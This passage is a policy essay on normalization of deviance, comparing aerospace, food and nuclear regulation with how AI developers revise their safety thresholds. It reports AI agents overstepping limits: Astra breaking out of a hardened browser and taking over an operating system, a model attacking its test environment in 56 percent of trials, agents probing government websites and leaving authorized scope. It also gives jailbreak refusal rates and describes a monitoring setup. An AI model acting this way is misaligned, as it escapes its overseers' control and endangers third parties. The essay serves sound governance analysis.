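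Over the same years, Boeing expanded the MAX's MCAS software, which pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing increased how far each activation could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let the software rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing assessed each change as acceptable, and that a congressional investigation found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification. Faulty readings from the single sensor then led to two crashes.

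Delegating safety checks isn't in itself drift. The FAA had decades of generally good results from delegating to Boeing, but those results came from older systems and weren't evidence that the new software was safe. The agency has since been more cautious. In 2019 it took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections directly with its own.

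A regulator can record violations without doing much about them, as happened at a Boar's Head deli-meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia. State inspectors worked there on behalf of the federal Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). In the year to 2 August 2024, they wrote 69 reports of violations, describing mold, insects, dripping water and old meat on equipment. A federal team had already found major deficiencies in 2022, but the plant stayed open.

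Listeria, a bacterium that can grow in refrigerated food, then spread in the plant's products. It put 60 people in hospital, and 10 died. FSIS suspended the plant at the end of July 2024, and Boar's Head later closed it indefinitely. The company blamed a process it used only for liverwurst, so the recorded violations may not have caused the outbreak directly. But FSIS's review found that poor sanitation had contributed.

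An inspector who got one leak fixed could reasonably close that report, but somebody also needed to ask why the plant kept leaking. FSIS had few ways to increase the pressure gradually, because it can't fine a meat plant. It can hold products or take equipment out of use, but its main sanction beyond that is to suspend inspection. Supporters of graduated penalties could argue that rising fines would have given FSIS a step in between. Supporters of shutdown could reply that 69 reports show what happens when inspectors have a milder option, and that a rule requiring suspension after, say, ten reports in three months would have forced a decision.

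### When the limit itself moves

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how it limits radiation. The NRC's standards rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds some risk of cancer and that the risk is proportional to the dose:

$$\text{added risk} = k \times D.$$

Here $D$ is the dose, and a common value for $k$ is about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. A nuclear plant may expose a member of the public to at most 1 millisievert a year, about a third of what an average American gets from natural sources. On this model, each year at the limit adds about a 1 in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer. Even below the limit, plants must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA).

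The order argues that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and makes plants protect people from doses smaller than those they get from nature. It directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead and to finish its new rules within 18 months. Supporters of a change point out that no study can clearly detect harm from doses this small. They also argue that expensive rules keep coal and gas plants running, and that pollution from those plants kills people.

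Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is putting well-established standards at risk without a tested replacement. They attribute much of the pressure to AI companies that want nuclear electricity quickly, and also warn that the NRC is losing its independence. The scientific case for the current model is also stronger than the order suggests. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per gray of radiation, with no sign that low doses were harmless. Most of the workers' doses were above the public limit of 1 millisievert, so the study can't establish the risk at that level.

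In 2021 the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model because it didn't think the evidence justified a change. Over the next four years, the science changed much less than the government's desire to build reactors, so this looks more like drift than learning. A government can still openly accept slightly more risk in return for more electricity, but it should defend that tradeoff rather than claim that the risk has turned out to be smaller.

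### Does a shutdown-only rule prevent drift?

Supporters of a shutdown-only rule can plausibly argue that it would keep tolerance for exceedances from growing. If every exceedance stops the activity, nobody gets used to small ones, and a regulator can't write 69 reports and leave the plant open.

NASA's launch constraint is a useful test because on paper it was a rule of this kind. A serious unsolved problem was supposed to block the next launch, with no milder sanction. But NASA could lift a constraint if it had "sufficient rationale" to believe the problem wouldn't recur on the next flight. The manager who had imposed the constraint waived it for each launch. At a hearing, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident discussed a problem report with a handwritten note on it: "constraint can be lifted by project manager."

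NASA headquarters apparently didn't know about the constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. One of them testified that he recommended this "because I was asked to do it". NASA's tracking system marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Managers later called the entry an error.

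NASA also worked around the problem by changing its tests. It blamed the failed seal of April 1985 on a leak check that had used too little air pressure, and raised the pressure for later flights. But higher pressure also blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint had risen from 12 to 56 percent after an earlier increase in pressure, and it reached 88 percent after this one. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each joint passed the check.

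A shutdown-only rule can therefore shift tolerance for exceedances into waivers, test methods and definitions. It may even increase the pressure to loosen them, because admitting an exceedance has more serious consequences.

The rule works better when it applies automatically. A reactor that reaches a preset pressure shuts itself down before anyone can grant a waiver, and engineers can check later whether the setting was right. A waiting period like Anthropic's fourteen days could work the same way if a new model's access to research computers stayed locked until the period ended. We have no study comparing how fast tolerance grows under automatic and discretionary enforcement, so this conclusion rests on a handful of cases.

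### Safeguards against drift

A waiver should expire on a stated date. NASA's 1983 waiver of the backup rule had no such date and was still in effect when Challenger flew. The banking rules for failing institutions are better because a decision to postpone a takeover lapses after 90 days. If Harrow needed a waiver for a late test, the regulator could give it 14 days and require a different official to approve any extension. That official should see the original limit and every earlier waiver, since comparing each request only with the last one would allow the drift to continue.

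A public log of exceedances would help outsiders notice a pattern. The public learned what inspectors had written about the Jarratt plant only in August 2024, when CBS News obtained the records. There is decent evidence from drinking water that disclosure changes behavior. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied Massachusetts water suppliers after a 1996 law required the larger ones to mail customers a yearly report of any violations. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

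An AI developer's customers may care less about a breached threshold than a family does about its tap water. A log could also make exceedances look normal if it listed dozens and the regulator never acted on them. The regulator should therefore have to publish its response beside each entry, including any decision to do nothing.

Near misses belong in the log too, but people have to report them first. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research that found NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasized both safety and the importance of the project. NASA was recording few near misses when it launched the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off and damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts. NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

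The separate safety office that NASA set up after Challenger hadn't prevented this. The presidential commission wanted the office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to Vaughan, the office never got that authority, and local safety staff were still funded by the programs they were checking. An outside panel was more independent but inspected too rarely, and it heard mainly about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

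The board that investigated the Columbia accident therefore recommended creating an independent engineering authority with sole power to waive technical requirements. NASA adopted a version of this and flew the remaining 22 shuttle missions without losing another crew. This record is weak evidence for the reform, because at the shuttle's overall accident rate NASA had about a 72 percent chance of flying 22 safe missions anyway.

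An AI regulator could follow the same principle by having one body revise thresholds and another enforce them. Officials facing an unpopular shutdown could not then avoid it by changing the limit. The body that revises thresholds would need its own budget and its own access to test results, or it would end up approving whatever analysis the developer sent.

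## How AI developers have treated their own thresholds

AI developers write their own thresholds, test their own models against them and decide when to revise them. If tolerance for exceeding limits could grow at NASA and Boeing, which had at least some outside supervision, it could easily grow at an AI company. The record is only about three years long, but developers usually publish each version of their framework, so anyone can compare their promises across versions.

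### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A more capable model needed a higher "AI Safety Level", meaning stronger safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

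Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that exception much more central. In this version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are in the industry list, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

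- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

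If Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, neither promise applies, so Anthropic may continue with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry. This is probably when the public would most want somebody to stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost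 quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It admits that this hasn't happened yet, and says it revised the policy before reaching the higher levels. But some of its models were already so close to the biology thresholds that it couldn't say whether they had crossed them.

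Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

The new version restricts Anthropic's decisions less but requires the company to disclose more about them. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

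### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety policy, some with a marked-up copy showing the changes. By July 2026 it had revised version 3.0 four times and reworded a threshold in three of those revisions.

In February, the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing, with a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to replace the rare expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting such a specialist. The weapon now needs to be only about as harmful as COVID-19.

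The new wording requires less harm but more help from the model. A model that was very useful for part of the work might have reached the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the change would track the threat better, and it may well do so. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 fourteen days later, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the model against both versions.

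The threshold for automated AI research has changed too. In February, it applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, it applies if either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

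Anthropic has decided that AI tools wouldn't meet the second test if they only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have fallen to half that rate without them. Although the tools would have doubled the rate of progress in that case, the threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement. That is a sensible distinction, but the same threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so it affects when Anthropic has to delay and when it must let outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report. This decision could postpone both duties.

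Anthropic's change log also includes smaller revisions:

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can replicate by itself gets more testing, not stronger safeguards automatically | Looser | Less dangerous than the company had assumed |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outrun testing |
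| October 2024 | Full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests left little time for better ones |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Looser | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger |
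| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None stated |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, instead of everyone with regular clearance | Looser | Some information is too sensitive |

The most awkwardly timed revision came in May 2025, when Anthropic relaxed the security standard eight days before first applying it to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic justified the change by how it expected attackers to behave, not by cost or competition, and it may have been right. But a company about to face a standard shouldn't be the only one deciding whether that standard is too strict.

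### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI (2023) described its first Preparedness Framework as a living document and allowed further development of a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to High or below. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more specific about models at the Critical level, for which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

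For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next flagship, had reached this level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

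On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as the company's first Critical model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had found itself.

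OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with its hacking abilities restricted. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the most advanced abilities, and others doing defensive work would get access later. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

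### Did the threshold work?

There is a good case that OpenAI took its Critical threshold seriously. It told the public about the problem within a day, before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is expensive at this scale. OpenAI also didn't raise the threshold to avoid it. The definition of Critical it used in August and September 2026 is almost identical to the one from April 2025.

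Some of the safeguards seem to have improved the model's behavior too. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra tried it in none.

The argument that OpenAI did not keep to its threshold starts with the word "halt", because OpenAI stopped only some of Astra's development in August. It could reply that the rule applied only once it had found Astra to be Critical, which it announced on 1 September. But under that interpretation, a developer could keep working as long as the evidence stayed uncertain. OpenAI also restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before the announcement.

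The framework also lets OpenAI end a halt by *specifying* a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient on the same day that it set out what it thought they had to achieve, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI kept $C^{*}$ fixed but settled $S^{*}$ after it knew that $C$ was at least close to $C^{*}$. Everyone who made the decision worked for OpenAI, since an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

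Astra's safeguards are difficult to judge from the published numbers. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also screen requests, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give a figure for the two layers together. The 8.5 percent of requests that the model didn't refuse is far above the 1 percent that Stelling and colleagues suggested as a possible limit for successful jailbreaks, but if the classifiers stopped 90 percent of those requests, only 0.85 percent would succeed.

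The threshold made OpenAI slow down and add protection, but it didn't lead to the full halt that most readers of the framework would have expected. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI may have specified its Critical standard internally before August.

OpenAI hadn't changed the framework before the Astra decision, but it started rewriting it soon afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants to cover training and internal use better, which would make the framework stricter. Whether the new version keeps the duty to halt will be a better indication of drift than anything OpenAI did in August.

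### Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on the risk of AI manipulating people. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its framework. It had decided to track only risks that meet certain criteria, including that the risk is measurable and that its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Political manipulation fits these criteria poorly. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its own framework.

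The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

xAI's record shows delay more than drift. It was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It met the date with a draft that covered only future models, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline. The finished framework came out in August, six weeks after xAI had released Grok 4.

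One of xAI's limits requires its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test that pressures them to lie. The limit is precise enough for a regulator to enforce easily, but it would allow a model that lied 49 percent of the time on the test.

### Pauses that no threshold required

The best evidence against drift is that developers have repeatedly stopped valuable work. After a two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models because its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

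Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed training its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models. It made these decisions after dropping its broader promise to pause. In April it had added to its policy that it might pause even when its remaining promises did not require it, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was thus willing to pause without a binding promise, at least in a year when AI agents were attacking real companies.

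A company that had come to see exceeding thresholds as normal probably wouldn't have done all this. But accidents and alarming behavior prompted most of these pauses, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop a developer before an accident. OpenAI paused again less than a month after restarting its largest run. It may have become quicker to react or restarted too soon.

The conditions for resuming were also vague. In August OpenAI wanted smaller training runs to test its safeguards and provide "more evidence of alignment", that is, that its models behave as intended. It didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and the large run resumed ten days later. OpenAI didn't need outside permission to resume, whereas a reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit needs the regulator's permission to restart.

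### Is this normalization of deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are already observable in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from past success.** Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
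- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases, or may not influence them.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers define and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them, and outsiders fall further behind in expertise each year.

The evidence is strongest that independent oversight is weak, since the frameworks themselves show how much developers decide alone. AI developers had almost no outside oversight to begin with and now have slightly more, so "erosion" isn't quite the right word. The evidence for secrecy relies heavily on researchers who quit in protest. They know their companies well but aren't a representative sample.

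Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof" and that companies learning under difficult conditions might revise their policies in the same way. They also acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) are even more cautious in *Deviant Machines*. They examined 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules, mostly during training or testing. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed problematic behavior in late May, but the response was inadequate and testing resumed after a partial fix. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that normalization "remains a hypothesis", although this sequence looks like the start of it. One episode per organization can't show that a company repeatedly accepted a warning sign, and the record of decisions is too short to test. They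 also had no documented cases of a company noticing a warning and preventing an incident, because such cases rarely become public.

Framework revisions provide a longer record, which Lemieux and Abouzeid didn't examine. Barkett and colleagues suggest using it to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, but if they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, with language becoming more permissive and exceptions for competition more entrenched.

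By this test, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy looks like both learning and drift. Anthropic says it learned that capability tests were ambiguous, but it also cites its rivals and the political climate. The policy's exception for competition has grown from an escape clause into a main feature, as the drift explanation predicts. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and Anthropic's new threshold for AI research fit the learning explanation better.

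Timing alone will rarely settle the matter, because competitive events are so frequent. Suppose rivals release an important model once every 30 days on average, at random. The chance that any given revision comes within 14 days after a release is then

$$1 - e^{-14/30} \approx 37\%.$$

About three of Anthropic's eight revisions would follow a rival's release that closely by coincidence. Researchers would need to study many more revisions, or see internal records showing why a company made each one.

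Judging from a short record, developers seem to have made their promises to stop more dependent on what rivals do. Anthropic announced its change and explained it at length, whereas the people Vaughan described at NASA sincerely failed to notice that their standards were slipping. Penalties should have more influence on a deliberate decision like Anthropic's than on a change nobody noticed.

### When the law enforces a developer's own promises

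Penalties could also influence what a developer promises. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep a separate document for legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

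A developer may have an innocent reason to keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy. The laws have their own definitions and required topics, and Anthropic points out that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from SB 53. But if California can enforce only the legal document, a developer could break the most ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without violating the law. The Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy is also part of the framework, or that a broken promise in it misled the public, but no court has decided this.

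A simple model shows why a developer might want to keep strict promises out of an enforceable document. Let $V$ be what a strict promise is worth to the developer, for example in recruiting staff and reassuring customers. Let $b$ be the chance that it will break the promise and $F$ the fine if it does. Including the promise pays only if

$$V > bF.$$

Suppose the promise is worth \$20 million to the developer, and the developer has a 5 percent chance of breaking it. With California's maximum fine of \$1 million, the expected cost is \$50,000, so the developer includes the promise. If California could instead fine the developer 3 percent of its \$65 billion in revenue, or \$1.95 billion, the expected cost would be \$97.5 million, and the developer would leave the promise out or make it too vague to break.

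Larger fines make a developer more careful about promises it has already made, but they also discourage it from making strict ones. A legislature that wants to raise fines should also set minimum thresholds, so that a developer can't escape the penalty by promising less.

The law could also let a stricter threshold take effect at once, but apply a weaker one only to models that the developer starts training after publishing the change. Under such a rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard wouldn't have applied to the model it released eight days later. If an old threshold turned out to be badly wrong, the developer could ask the regulator to approve an exception.
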